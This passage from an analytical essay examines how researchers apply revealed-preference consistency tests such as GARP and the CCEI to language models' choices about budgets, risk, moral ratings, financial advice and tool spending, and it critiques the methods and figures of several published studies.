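| Model and domain | One task at a time | All tasks in one prompt | 21 listed options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
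| GPT-4o, social | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3, risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, social | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, social | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, social | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

In the first column, all four models do about as well as people or better. Average human scores on comparable tasks range from 0.881 to 0.980 for risk and from 0.860 to 0.967 for social choices. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on both risk and social choices than the Americans who had done the GPT-3.5 tasks, and Qwen scored higher on social choices. Only Llama scored significantly lower than the Americans, and only on risk.

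The single prompt lowered the small models' scores most. Wang and colleagues found that random choosers score significantly lower than all four models did in the first column, but they don't give the random average. Random choosers averaged about 0.72 on the budgets used for GPT-3.5. If Wang and colleagues used similar budgets, Qwen's 0.739 for risk and Llama's 0.756 for social choices are barely better than chance.

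Wang and colleagues suggest that a single prompt gives a model less opportunity to reason through the tasks in sequence. A simpler possibility is that a small model, writing a long list of numbers for 25 pairs of returns, matches some answers to the wrong pairs. Such an answer can easily contradict the others. The Houtman–Maks index could distinguish a few misplaced answers from widespread inconsistency, but Wang and colleagues scored the choices only with the CCEI.

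GPT-3.5 had also done badly with listed options. Wang and colleagues conclude that two years of progress between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o removed the problem, though small models still have it. That seems right, although GPT-3.5 had only 11 options, and the finer list used later may have helped a little.

They did not reword the prices, so their experiment does not show whether progress has also fixed the problem with price framing. Varying the temperature between 0 and 1 had little effect, as did removing the hypothetical payment. Oddly, Qwen became less consistent as the stakes grew.

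### Copying from the transcript

If a model stays consistent by copying the earlier answers in its prompt, its score partly measures how well it follows a transcript.

Suppose a model starts each conversation by spending either 80% or 20% of its money on apples, more or less at random, and then keeps to that share because its earlier answers are in the prompt. If the share is 80%, it buys (80, 10) at prices (1, 2) and (40, 20) at prices (2, 1). If the share is 20%, it buys (20, 40) and (10, 80) at those prices. Spending a fixed share on each good maximises an ordinary utility function, so every conversation satisfies GARP and scores 1. But combining the purchase at prices (1, 2) from a 20% conversation with the purchase at (2, 1) from an 80% conversation gives (20, 40) and (40, 20), the contradictory pair from the running example, which has a CCEI of 0.80.

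A model that answers 25 tasks in one reply can also see its earlier answers as it writes each new one, so comparing the first two columns of the table does not show how much copying went on. The model may also use the worked example in the prompt as a template. Wang and colleagues found that including a worked example affected consistency in the social domain but not in the risk domain.

The cleanest solution is to start a new conversation for every task, which Andrews's result about ties also requires. Researchers who already have the data can instead mix decisions from different runs, as Chen and colleagues did for GPT-3.5. In the example above, every run passes but many mixtures fail. GPT-3.5's mixtures were nearly as consistent as its actual runs in most domains, so copying cannot have been the main source of its high scores. The averages for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 don't show whether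 the same is true of those models.

In an October 2025 revision of their paper, Wang and colleagues classify the GPT-3.5 experiment as a single-prompt design, but that label does not fit well with the description in the experiment's original appendix.

Wang and colleagues recommend asking for one decision at a time and keeping the conversation in the prompt, because people in an experiment also answer in sequence. The small models score highest in this format. People also remember their earlier choices, and memory may raise their scores too, so the format makes sense for comparing models with people. It is less suitable for testing whether a model has the same preferences in every conversation.

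### Do expert roles make models inconsistent?

Wang and colleagues assigned each model 14 roles that varied in gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation. For occupations, the prompt also listed the tasks that people in that job do. They compared each role with the no-role version across four models and two domains, and none of the 112 comparisons showed a significant change in the CCEI. Demographic labels had not changed GPT-3.5's consistency either.

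The roles did change the models' preferences. Wang and colleagues also had the models play short economic games, such as dividing money with another player or deciding how small an offer to accept. Roles significantly changed the decisions in 36% of comparisons, and in 48% of those involving an occupation. The two results are compatible because a model keeps the same role throughout a run, so the role can shift its preferences without making its choices contradict each other.

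Listing the options had a similar effect. It significantly changed 55% of the decisions in the games and affected all four models, including the two whose CCEI had not changed. A model can therefore have a perfect score in each format and still show different preferences in each.

Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reports a very different result for roles. Wen instructed o1-mini, a small OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers, to act as a biotechnology expert, an economist or a basic agent with no speciality. Each agent made 100 sets of 25 choices between two products with a budget of 100 points. The mean CCEI was 0.127 for the biotechnology expert and 0.298 for the economist.

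| Chooser | GARP violations | Mean CCEI |
|---|---|---|
| People (from the GPT-3.5 study) | 50 | 0.960 |
| GPT (from the GPT-3.5 study) | 3 | 0.873 |
| Basic agent | 99 | 0.916 |
| Basic agent (new) | 70 | 0.850 |
| Biotechnology expert | 88 | 0.127 |
| Economist | 100 | 0.298 |

Several of these numbers look wrong. Wen attributes the GPT row to Chen and colleagues, but they reported averages of 0.997 to 0.999 for GPT-3.5 on the standard prompts, and Andrews also describes the scores as that high. The row's average is also inconsistent with its violation count. The violations column seems to count runs, since no agent has more than 100. If only three runs out of 100 violated GARP, the other 97 scored 1, and the average could not be below 0.97.

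The biotechnology expert's row has the same problem. If 88 runs violated GARP, the 12 that passed would contribute 0.12 to the average, so the 88 would average less than 0.01. A chooser that spends all its points could not score that low on the budgets used for GPT-3.5. Prices there ranged from 1 to 10 points per unit, so a bundle that cost 100 points on one occasion always cost at least 10 on another, and the CCEI could not fall below 0.10. Wen describes the task as consistent with the earlier one but doesn't state the range of prices.

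Wen also gives no scores for random choosers, which matters because both experts scored far below the level of random choice on the GPT-3.5 budgets. Confusion alone does not usually produce scores that low. To score that low, a chooser would have to spend heavily on the more expensive good when prices were near their extremes. But the experts leaned slightly towards the cheaper good overall, with demand correlations of −0.175 and −0.369. (Wen describes these correlations as agreement with human choices, but the entry for people is −0.75, which makes sense only as a correlation between price and quantity.) An error in recording the answers or calculating the index would explain these results more easily than an expert role would.

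Wen's explanation is that specialists pursue the goals of their field at the expense of general economic rationality. For instance, a biotechnology expert might spend too much on safety. But a chooser that always spends everything on safety is perfectly consistent. Until someone reruns the experiment and includes random choosers with the same budgets, the null result from Wang and colleagues is better evidence of how roles affect scores.

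### An investment game scored upside down

Maxime Morge, a professor at Université Claude Bernard Lyon 1, ran a similar test on another set of models. The results appear in the public documentation of *PyGAAMAS*, a software project at LIRIS, a computer science laboratory in Lyon. In the game, an investor divides 100 points between two assets with random returns, 25 times. Each model played the game 30 times at temperature 0.

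GPT-4.5, Llama 3.3 and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 1, followed by Qwen3, Mistral Small and Mixtral. Llama 3 scored between 0.2 and 0.74, and a model labelled only "DeepSeek-R1" scored between 0.15 and 0.83. The documentation implies that this label refers to a version with fewer than 7 billion parameters, so the result probably doesn't apply to the full DeepSeek-R1.

The formula in the documentation casts doubt on the whole ranking because it uses the return on each point as the price, when the price is the inverse of the return. This makes the asset with the higher return look more expensive.

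One round has returns of 0.8 and 0.5 dollars per point, and a second round swaps them. For these two rounds, the table shows what four simple rules would score if the code follows the published formula, and what they should score.

| Rule | Points at (0.8, 0.5) | Points at (0.5, 0.8) | CCEI by the formula | Correct CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the better-paying asset | (100, 0) | (0, 100) | 0.63 | 1 |
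| In proportion to returns | (62, 38) | (38, 62) | 0.90 | 1 |
| Half on each | (50, 50) | (50, 50) | 1 | 1 |
| All on the worse-paying asset | (0, 100) | (100, 0) | 1 | 0.63 |

An investor gets the lowest score for always backing the better asset and a perfect score for always backing the worse one. Llama 3 may therefore have scored badly because it chose sensibly. GPT-4.5 may have scored 1 by splitting its points evenly, which would be consistent but would show little about how it responds to returns. In another of the project's games, GPT-4.5 kept a median of $50 when dividing $100 with another player.

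The ranking also changed between versions. In an earlier version, Morge ranked Mistral Small as the most consistent of three models, with scores always above 0.75. The later version's closing summary still ranks it first, although three models now have perfect scores. Comparing these results with other experiments would require recalculating them from the original choices.

### No room at the top

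The CCEI cannot rank the strongest models because they all score close to the maximum of 1, as GPT-3.5 already did in 2023. Wang and colleagues planned their experiment to detect differences of 0.01, but a model that starts at 0.994 can improve by at most 0.006.

Rankings of models that score near the maximum can be misleading. In the social domain, GPT-4o and the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B both averaged 0.994 when they answered one task at a time, and GPT-3.5 had averaged 0.997. These scores don't show that GPT-4o was only as rational as Qwen, or slightly less rational than GPT-3.5. The experiments used different prompts and temperatures, and a few mild violations can move an average by 0.003.

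A difference between scores can be statistically significant but far too small to matter. DeepSeek-V3's social score rose from 0.999 to 1.000 when it received all the tasks in one prompt, and Wang and colleagues found the difference significant at the 1% level. Even a difference this small can be significant with 100 runs and very little variation between them. Wang and colleagues report that the single prompt significantly changed six of the eight scores, but two of those six changes were tiny improvements by the large models.

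Presenting the tasks together separated large models from small ones much better than presenting them one at a time. On the risk tasks, GPT-4o's lead over Qwen grew from 0.02 to 0.26. This wider gap may have more to do with how well the models handle a long prompt than with how stable their preferences are.

Comparisons with people are also less informative when scores cluster near the maximum of 1. Wang and colleagues ran a version of the Turing test in which they drew one CCEI from a model and one from a person, then compared how likely each was under the distribution of human scores. All four models passed, and random choosers failed. But GPT-4o's score for risk tied with the person's in 93% of draws, and two people's scores tied in 87%. Most people score high on these tasks, so any chooser that reliably scores near 1 will pass.

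The two-good, 25-round format is carried over from human experiments. More demanding tasks, with more budgets or a third good, would leave more room for scores to differ. Andrews points out that researchers can collect such data much more easily from language models than from people, who get tired and have to be paid.

### Models from 2026

No published budget test appears to cover a model released in 2026. Andrews's August 2026 survey of earlier tests on language models includes no such test. It is therefore unknown whether the newest models would score 1 on the standard task, though it would be surprising if they did worse than GPT-4o.

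The closest newer work, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), uses menus instead of budgets. It asked twelve models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4, to choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, and each question came in a separate session, so they had no earlier answers to copy.

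Most models also score at or near the maximum on some of these tests. All twelve models got a perfect score for preferring an investment that was better in both respects. On a test for cycles among three investments, eleven models scored above 0.95 and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

The models differed much more when Buchanan and Foster added a third option that was clearly worse than one of the original two. Such an option should not affect the odds of choosing one original over the other. On an index where 1 means no effect, the scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4o at 0.301 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet at 0.503. The small Llama model scored highest, so a harder test does not necessarily rank models by their general ability. The single-letter format prevents a model from reasoning before it answers, and the results might differ if it could.

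General ability is also a poor guide to how well a model uses a budget. *$R^3$-Bench* (2026) measures how far each model falls short of the best use it could make of a budget shared between several problems, given what it can solve when it faces the problems separately. Shortfalls differed by 10 to 21 percentage points between models with similar general ability, and by 12 to 19 between models further apart. This measure has a right answer, so strong models can still fail. It doesn't test consistency, because a model that wastes its budget in the same way every time could still satisfy GARP.

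Recent models contradict themselves when the form of the question changes. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment with 25,920 calls to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The models tended to choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one but, in a separate session, put a higher selling price on the unlikely one. A budget task would not reveal this contradiction, because all its choices take the same form.

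## Can the test be used on moral choices, advice and menus without prices?

Researchers have applied revealed-preference tests to language models' moral opinions, financial advice and choices between investments. Where there is no budget, researchers need a substitute for prices, because prices are what turn a choice into evidence of a strict preference.

Suppose a chooser sees a menu with only two bundles, (20, 40) and (40, 20), and picks the first one day and the second the next. Neither bundle was cheaper, so a chooser that likes them equally could make both choices. Indifference can explain any set of choices from menus like this, so no such dataset can fail the test. In the running example, the chooser passed up a saving of 20 each time, which rules out indifference.

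One way around this is to assume that the chooser is never indifferent. Under that assumption, picking A over B, B over C and C over A forms a violation cycle. The Houtman–Maks index still works on such data, but the CCEI and the money pump index don't, because they require prices.

Another way is to ask each question many times and treat how often a model picks an option as the strength of its preference. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) did this with ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, which chose between gambles such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of $4.75. Each answer was limited to a single token (a word or part of a word), because some models otherwise wrote text without a usable choice. Under one of the two versions of transitivity tested, a model that picks A over B at least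 half the time, and B over C at least half the time, must also pick A over C at least half the time. In 600 tests on 60,000 choices, Song and colleagues found substantial evidence of a violation only 11 times, always in models tuned for chat or for following instructions.

Andrews also cites less favourable 2026 work by Tak and co-authors. It found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility, which include transitivity, though models that did more reasoning complied much better.

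### Putting a price on a moral opinion

Seror assigned artificial prices to moral opinions in a test of 39 models, using answers from October 2024. The models rated their agreement with five statements on a scale from 0 to 5. One statement was that withholding the truth to prevent emotional harm is acceptable, and another was that using personal data without consent is acceptable if society benefits significantly.

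*Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024), which sets out the theory behind the method, assumes that the chooser has an ideal set of answers and is less satisfied the further it moves from that ideal. It does not assume that more is better, because someone whose honest rating is 2 does not want to give a 5.

In a simplified version with two statements, the two ratings have to add up to 4. The model can then raise one rating only by lowering the other, as if each point had a price of 1 and the model had a budget of 4. If its ideal ratings are (4, 2), the closest it can get is (3, 1).

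This choice is also evidence about answers below the budget line, such as (1, 1). Satisfaction rises along the straight path from (1, 1) to the ideal, and the path crosses the budget line at (2.5, 1.5). That point is therefore better than (1, 1), and so is anything the model prefers to it. This argument replaces the assumption that more is better, but it works only if the model could have chosen (2.5, 1.5), and it could not, because ratings have to be whole numbers.

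In the experiment, the model had a budget of 12, and points cost 2 on one statement and 1 on the other four. Seror also varied whether points raised a statement's rating from 0 or lowered it from 5. The 32 possible combinations of directions and five price lists made 160 rounds. An extra round without restrictions gave the model's ideal answer. If that answer cost 12 or less, the calculation measured every rating from the opposite end of its scale, which always puts the ideal answer over budget.

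The CCEI works as before, with these costs in place of money. Seror let the models choose from lists because models often make arithmetic mistakes when they have to satisfy a constraint themselves. Each list had 100 options, drawn at random from the 521 sets of ratings that cost exactly 12, so a model's favourite was available only about one time in five. Even a model with perfectly stable opinions could therefore violate GARP, so Seror compared the models' scores with those of random choosers instead of checking whether they were close to 1.

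### How strong is the moral result?

For each model, Seror simulated 1,000 random datasets and calculated the share that scored at least as high as the model. In the April 2025 version of the paper, nine models passed at the 10% level, seven of them at 5% and two at 1%:

| Significance level | Models that passed, out of 39 | Expected if all 39 chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 7 | 2 |
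| 10% | 9 | 4 |

The two models that passed at 1% were an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Sonnet.

Seven passes at the 5% level are more than chance would usually produce. If the models were independent, the probability of seven or more by chance would be about 0.3%. But several were versions of the same product, so the evidence is weaker than that figure implies.

The results also cannot establish which of the seven models have consistent moral preferences, because testing 39 models gives 39 chances of a lucky score. The usual Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests, would require a result below 0.13%, and the best model's was 0.6%. General ability doesn't explain which models passed. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters passed, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did not.

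At the other end, five models scored so low that more than 95% of their random datasets did at least as well. Chance would produce two or three such models. The chooser in the running example, who buys more of whichever fruit is more expensive, also does worse than random. So the models were probably not all picking at random, but their way of choosing sometimes made them less consistent than random choice would have.

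The raw scores were low, between 0.33 and 0.42 for the seven models that passed. Seror regards them as a lower bound because so many options were missing from the lists. Using 160 rounds also gives more chances for one bad cycle than the usual 25. Simulating a perfectly consistent chooser with the same lists would show how far the design alone can lower the score.

Some of the scores do not fit the published design. With whole-number ratings and prices of 1 and 2, every cost ratio should be a multiple of 1/12, or of 1/18 where the calculation switched to the opposite end of the scale. Four of the seven models that passed scored 0.400 or 0.385, which are multiples of neither, so the calculation probably differed from the description.

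Seror's estimates of the seven models' ideal answers ranged from 2.2 to 3.06, close to the midpoint of 2.5. Seror interprets this as a largely shared and neutral moral outlook, but random answers would also average 2.5 on every statement, because the restrictions are symmetrical around the midpoint. Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) rated all five statements 0 when it could answer freely, yet its estimated ideals were between 2.2 and 2.8. Seror suggests that the model may have been censoring itself in the free round, but nearly random choices in the other 160 rounds would explain the gap just as well.

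### Whose preferences does an adviser reveal?

A budget test of financial advice has ordinary prices, but it is less clear whose preferences the choices should reflect. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (Kim, Kovach and colleagues, 2026) studies models that recommend investments to customers. The first version, from January 2024, tested GPT-4 on the kind of risk task that GPT-3.5 had done. GPT-4 made its own choices, advised a customer it had no information about, and advised customers after being shown 25 of their earlier choices.

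| GPT-4's role | Mean CCEI | Distance from expected utility (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding for itself | 0.998 | 0.106 |
| Advising an unknown customer | 1.000 | 0.144 |
| Advising a customer with 25 known choices | 0.970 | 0.849 |

GPT-4 was more consistent than people in all three roles, on both measures.

Expected utility is a stricter standard than GARP. Suppose that an apple now pays a dollar in one of two equally likely events, and a pear pays a dollar in the other. Somebody whose only purchase is (20, 40) at prices (1, 2) satisfies GARP. But (40, 20) offers the same chances of the same prizes for 80 instead of 100, so no expected-utility maximiser who wants more money would buy (20, 40).

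An adviser that told every customer to split the money evenly would have a CCEI of 1 but might suit none of them. Following a customer more closely can even lower the score. The customers in the last row of the table were real people from an earlier experiment, and their choices were less consistent than GPT-4's, so advice that imitated them would lose some consistency too.

Kim and colleagues describe a customer who made dominated choices, like paying 100 for the bundle above when 80 would have bought the same chances. Given that customer's data, GPT-4 also recommended dominated choices. Whether this is a failure depends on whether an adviser should follow customers' past choices or what they would want if someone pointed out the mistake, and no consistency index can settle that.

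To test whether the advice fitted the person, the researchers simulated choices for 100 customers with known preferences. They generated the choices from a utility function with two parameters, risk aversion and disappointment aversion (extra weight on the worse of the two outcomes). They gave GPT-4 between 1 and 175 of each customer's choices, estimated both parameters from its recommendations, and used regressions to compare the estimates with the true values. A slope of 1 would mean that the advice fully reflected differences between customers, and a slope of 0 that it ignored them.

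For risk aversion, the slope was 0.002 when GPT-4 had seen one choice. It was significantly positive with 10 choices and kept rising as GPT-4 saw more. For disappointment aversion, the slope was still near zero after 175 choices, so customers who differed only in how much they minded the worse outcome got much the same advice.

The April 2026 version tests GPT-5, Gemini and Claude by comparing their recommendations directly with the best choices for each simulated customer. The advice generally improved as the models saw more choices. GPT-5 was still better at learning risk aversion than disappointment aversion. Gemini did best with strongly disappointment-averse customers, and Claude learned well across the widest range of preferences.

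The default advice also changed. With no data about the customer, GPT-4's recommendations implied moderate risk aversion, while GPT-5's maximised the expected return. Both policies satisfy GARP, so two models with equally good scores could give a customer very different advice.

### Reading preferences from token scores

Buchanan and Foster's menus of investments have no prices, but one investment is clearly better than another if it has a higher expected return and less risk. For seven of their twelve models, they could also read the numbers behind each choice, so they did not have to infer preferences from the choices.

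A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. If u_A and u_B are the scores of the answers "A" and "B" and τ is the temperature, the odds of choosing A over B are

P(A)/P(B) = exp((u_A − u_B)/τ).

At a temperature of 1, a gap of 1 between the scores for A and B means the model picks A 2.7 times as often as B. Someone who sees only the choices has to estimate the gap by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. Twenty answers of "A" in a row could come from a gap of 3 or a gap of 30, and at temperature 0 even a tiny gap produces "A" every time. Someone who sees the scores can read the gap from a single pass, but only for models whose weights are public. Buchanan and Foster had to ask the OpenAI and Anthropic models each question 20 to 50 times.

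They prove that this rule is mathematically the same as a standard economic model in which each option has a utility plus random noise. The proof holds whatever the scores represent, so it does not show that a language model has preferences. The scores within one menu always form a ranking, so contradictions can appear only between menus.

The scores also combine the model's preference for an investment with its preference for a label or place in the list. To separate the two, Buchanan and Foster presented each pair twice, swapping the options the second time. Suppose being the better investment adds 2 to an option's score and being option A adds 3. When the better investment is A, A leads by 3 + 2 = 5. After the swap, A leads by 3 − 2 = 1, so the model would usually answer "A" both times. Half the difference between the two leads is 2, which is the preference for the better investment without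 the effect of position.

This matters for interpreting the six diagnostics. Besides testing whether models prefer the better investment (monotonicity), avoid cycles (transitivity) and ignore a clearly worse third option (independence of irrelevant alternatives), Buchanan and Foster tested:

- completeness: the model puts its probability on the permitted answers
- reflexivity: two identical investments get equal probability
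- continuity: as an investment gradually improves from worse than another to better, the model passes through indifference.

The perfect monotonicity scores and near-perfect transitivity scores come from preferences with the effect of position removed. The model's choices would be less consistent for a user who asks each question once, because position would still affect the answers.

Most models did worst on reflexivity. GPT-4o scored 0.009 out of 1, which means that it chose the same label more than 99% of the time when the two investments were identical. Position also affected some choices between different investments, according to a table in Buchanan and Foster's appendix. For the seven models with public weights, position never overrode a clearly better investment. But when one option offered a higher return for more risk, these models chose the same position before and after the options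 were swapped in 14% of pairs. This rose to 42% when the two options were about equally attractive. These results contradict the argument in Buchanan and Foster's main text that position bias has no economic consequence because it decides the choice only when the investments are the same.

The scores for irrelevant alternatives are harder to interpret, because a model that chose entirely at random would get a perfect score on both this diagnostic and reflexivity. In this table, the second column shows how much one extra percentage point of expected return multiplies the odds of choosing an investment, with the penalty for risk held fixed:

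| Model | Effect of one point of return on the odds | Reflexivity | Irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | × 1.04 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | × 1.10 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | × 1.18 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | × 1.28 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | × 1.36 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | × 1.88 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | × 4.40 | 0.000 | 0.122 |

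The small Llama model scored best on irrelevant alternatives but responds least to the returns on offer, while Gemma 4 scored worst and responds most. A low score can therefore reflect strong preferences as well as unstable ones. The odds of choosing one option over another can also change without changing which option the model prefers, and GARP places no restriction on those odds.

### Measuring and changing a model's attitude to risk

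All twelve models were risk averse. Buchanan and Foster estimated how much by assuming that the utility of an investment with expected return μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of how widely returns vary), both in per cent, is

μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. The estimates ranged from 0.003 for the two Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral. The difference is large enough to change decisions. Offered one investment with a 10% return and a standard deviation of 30%, and another with 5% and 10%, the Qwen models would prefer the first and Ministral the second.

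These attitudes were more stable in some models than in others. When Buchanan and Foster replaced the sentences describing the investments with a compact list, the small Llama model's β fell from 0.009 to 0.00015, which is almost no risk aversion. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across three wordings. The small Llama model's transitivity score was above 0.97 under every wording, so its choices could be almost free of cycles each time while expressing very different attitudes to risk.

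Asking four small models to explain their reasoning before answering increased the measured effect of position in all four and reversed its direction in one.

Buchanan and Foster also trained the small Llama model to have a chosen attitude to risk. For each training menu, they calculated the score gap the target utility function implied and adjusted the model's weights to bring its actual gap closer. On new menus, a target β of 0.0045 produced an estimate of 0.00456, and a target of 0.0001 produced 0.000087. Both estimates are close to their targets, although the researchers wrongly say the targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals. Because they knew the target β in advance, the results are also good evidence that their method can measure a risk attitude when a model has one.

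The trained models scored above 0.98 on reflexivity, and 0.80 and 0.95 on irrelevant alternatives. But the training also directly penalised favouring a position and responding to a dominated option. An earlier training method mainly matched the score gaps. Models trained that way came equally close to both risk targets, but scored only 0.59 and 0.36 on irrelevant alternatives.

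## Does a high score show that a model has coherent goals?

A perfect score means that at least one utility function fits a model's choices. It doesn't single out one function, and it is no evidence about choices the experimenter never offered. A model can also get a perfect score by following a simple rule that ignores what the goods are.

### Many goals fit the same purchases

In the running example, buying (20, 40) at prices (1, 2) is consistent with buying (50, 50) at prices (1, 1). Two very different choosers could have made both purchases.

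The swapper will trade one fruit for the other. It values each pear at two apples up to the fortieth pear and at one apple after that, as in the utility function built earlier from the Afriat inequalities. The matcher wants the fruits in set combinations. Its utility from a apples and b pears is the smaller of a and 3b − 100, so once it has 20 apples and 40 pears, another pear is useless without more apples, and it takes three to get the pear's full value.

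| Prices | Swapper buys | Matcher buys |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (20, 40), or another bundle it likes equally | (20, 40) |
| (1, 1) | (50, 50), or another bundle it likes equally | (50, 50) |
| (2, 1) | (0, 100) | (28.6, 42.9) |
| (1, 3) | (100, 0) | (0, 33⅓) |

At prices (1, 3), one chooser spends its whole budget of 100 on the first good and the other spends it all on the second. GARP allows both purchases because the two earlier bundles would now cost 140 and 200. Neither chooser can afford those bundles, so nothing it buys at these prices can show that it prefers its purchase to them.

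Andrews also notes that many utility functions may fit the same finite dataset. More purchases narrow the range, and 25 budgets with widely varying prices narrow it much more than two do. But they narrow it only for the goods and prices in the test, so a hundred decisions about ham and tomatoes don't show how a model would trade off honesty against helpfulness.

### Rules that score 1 without weighing anything

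Each rule in this table gets a CCEI of 1 on any set of budgets, because its purchases maximise the utility function in the last column.

| Rule | Bought at (1, 2) | Bought at (2, 1) | Utility it mimics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend half on each good | (50, 25) | (25, 50) | a × b |
| Spend everything on the first-listed good | (100, 0) | (50, 0) | a |
| Spend everything on the cheaper good | (100, 0) | (0, 100) | a + b |
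| Buy equal quantities | (33⅓, 33⅓) | (33⅓, 33⅓) | the smaller of a and b |

GPT-3.5 seems to have followed another rule of this kind, dividing its points roughly in proportion to the returns in the prompt.

The half-and-half rule also gets a perfect −1 on the check for downward-sloping demand. A chooser that spends everything on the first-listed good may do equally well because of the correction for zero quantities in the GPT-3.5 experiment. If the correction moves 0.1% of the spending to the other good, this chooser also appears to divide its money in a fixed proportion, so its correlation is −1 too.

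Swapping the order of the goods exposes the first-listed rule. Suppose one prompt lists apples first, with apples priced at 2 and pears at 1, and another lists pears first, with apples priced at 1 and pears at 2. The chooser spends 100 on 50 apples in the first case and 100 on 50 pears in the second. Each purchase would have cost 50 at the other prompt's prices, so the CCEI falls to 0.50. Swapping doesn't affect the other three rules because they treat the goods alike.

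Changing the units in which goods are sold exposes inconsistency in two more simple rules. Suppose a chooser has 100 to spend and always buys the cheaper item. If an apple costs 1.2 and a pear 1.5, it buys 83⅓ apples. If an apple then costs 1 and a pear 2, but the prompt offers apples in bags of four, a bag costs 4, so the chooser buys 50 pears. The pears would have cost 75 on the first occasion and the apples 83⅓ on the second, so the two purchases contradict each other. Buying equal quantities can also fail, since one bag per pear means four apples per pear instead of one.

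The half-and-half rule still passes after both changes. Offered apples and rotten pears, a chooser following this rule would spend half its money on each and still score 1. That looks like a mistake only if we bring in a view about what is worth buying.

A chooser that always spends half its budget on each good might be following a rule, or it might want to maximise a × b. The budget task can't distinguish between the two, because they imply the same purchases. Other tasks can, such as naming a selling price or planning a series of trades. A chooser that wanted to maximise a × b would give answers consistent with that goal, while one with only a habit of splitting numbers in half might give any answer.

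### Does consistency carry over to other tasks?

The 2026 experiment on gambles suggests that a high score often does not show that a model has coherent goals. Models chose the gamble with the likelier prize but put a higher selling price on the one with the larger prize. A typical pair might have offered an 80% chance of $10 and a 25% chance of $32, each worth $8 on average. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found the same reversal of preference in people in 1971.

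The experiment had 28 pairs like this, plus eight in which one gamble was plainly better. Each pair appeared in three prompt formats, at each model's lowest and highest reasoning levels. The researcher asked for the choice and the two prices in separate sessions, ten times each for every combination.

If p is the share of answers that choose the likelier prize, and q is how often the likelier prize gets the higher price, the rate of disagreement is

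p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

For example, if a model chooses the likelier prize 80% of the time (p) but prices it higher only 35% of the time (q), the reversal rate is 59%. A model that answered at random would have a rate of 50%, so the rate alone can't distinguish real reversals from noise. The gap between p and q can, because it is the least disagreement possible however the answers are paired. Here it is 45 percentage points, while it would be close to zero for the model answering at random.

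| In the main prompt format | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between choices and prices | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the likelier prize, priced the larger one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| The opposite | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Least disagreement possible | 34.2% | 27.1% |

Most of the disagreement therefore leans consistently in one direction, and more reasoning reduced it but did not eliminate it. The models rarely contradicted themselves when one gamble was clearly better, so they could make easy comparisons.

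A model could answer each kind of question with perfect consistency and still show this pattern. If it always chose the likelier prize and always put a higher price on the larger one, neither its choices nor its prices would contain cycles. Each set of answers would get a perfect score on a consistency test, even though the two sets would imply opposite goals. The researcher suggests that a question about choice may draw attention to probabilities and a question about price to dollar amounts, though the data aren't enough to confirm this.

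In *EcoAgent-Bench*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied budgets in more realistic work. Their agents are language models that answer questions by calling tools, each with a price. A keyword search costs 18 units, reading a document 22, a wider web search 70, an automated deep-research tool 260 and a human expert 520. The benchmark has 304 tasks, each with a stated budget. Some tasks need an expensive tool, while others can be answered with a cheap search.

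Wu and colleagues varied the budget to see whether it affected decisions. On 115 questions that required deep research, the full path to the answer required about 322 units. GPT-5.4 never used the research tool on these questions with a budget of 202 units, which was too small to cover it. It used the tool once with 370 units and three times with 644. At each budget, it called no tools in at least 64% of attempts.

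By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro overspent when it had a larger budget. On 72 questions that cheap tools could answer, its average spending rose from 116 to 248 units as the budget rose from 90 to 480. With the largest budget, it bought deep research on 19.4% of these questions, up from 1.4%.

Wu and colleagues distinguish complying with a budget from conditioning on it. GPT-5.4 kept its spending low mostly by giving up or answering early. This would not violate GARP, because an agent that turns down the expensive tool at every budget never makes contradictory choices. The behaviour looks wrong only if one assumes that the agent aims to answer correctly and that a correct answer is worth 322 units.

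The failure could also be one of judgement rather than goals, since GPT-5.4 may not have noticed that it lacked the answer. The models attempted each question only once at each budget. Nobody has published scores on the standard budget task for the models in either experiment, so there is no direct case of a model that had a CCEI of 1 and then failed to carry that consistency over to other kinds of decision. The experiments do show that these models don't behave as though a single ranking guided every kind of decision.

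### Can choices alone reveal a goal?

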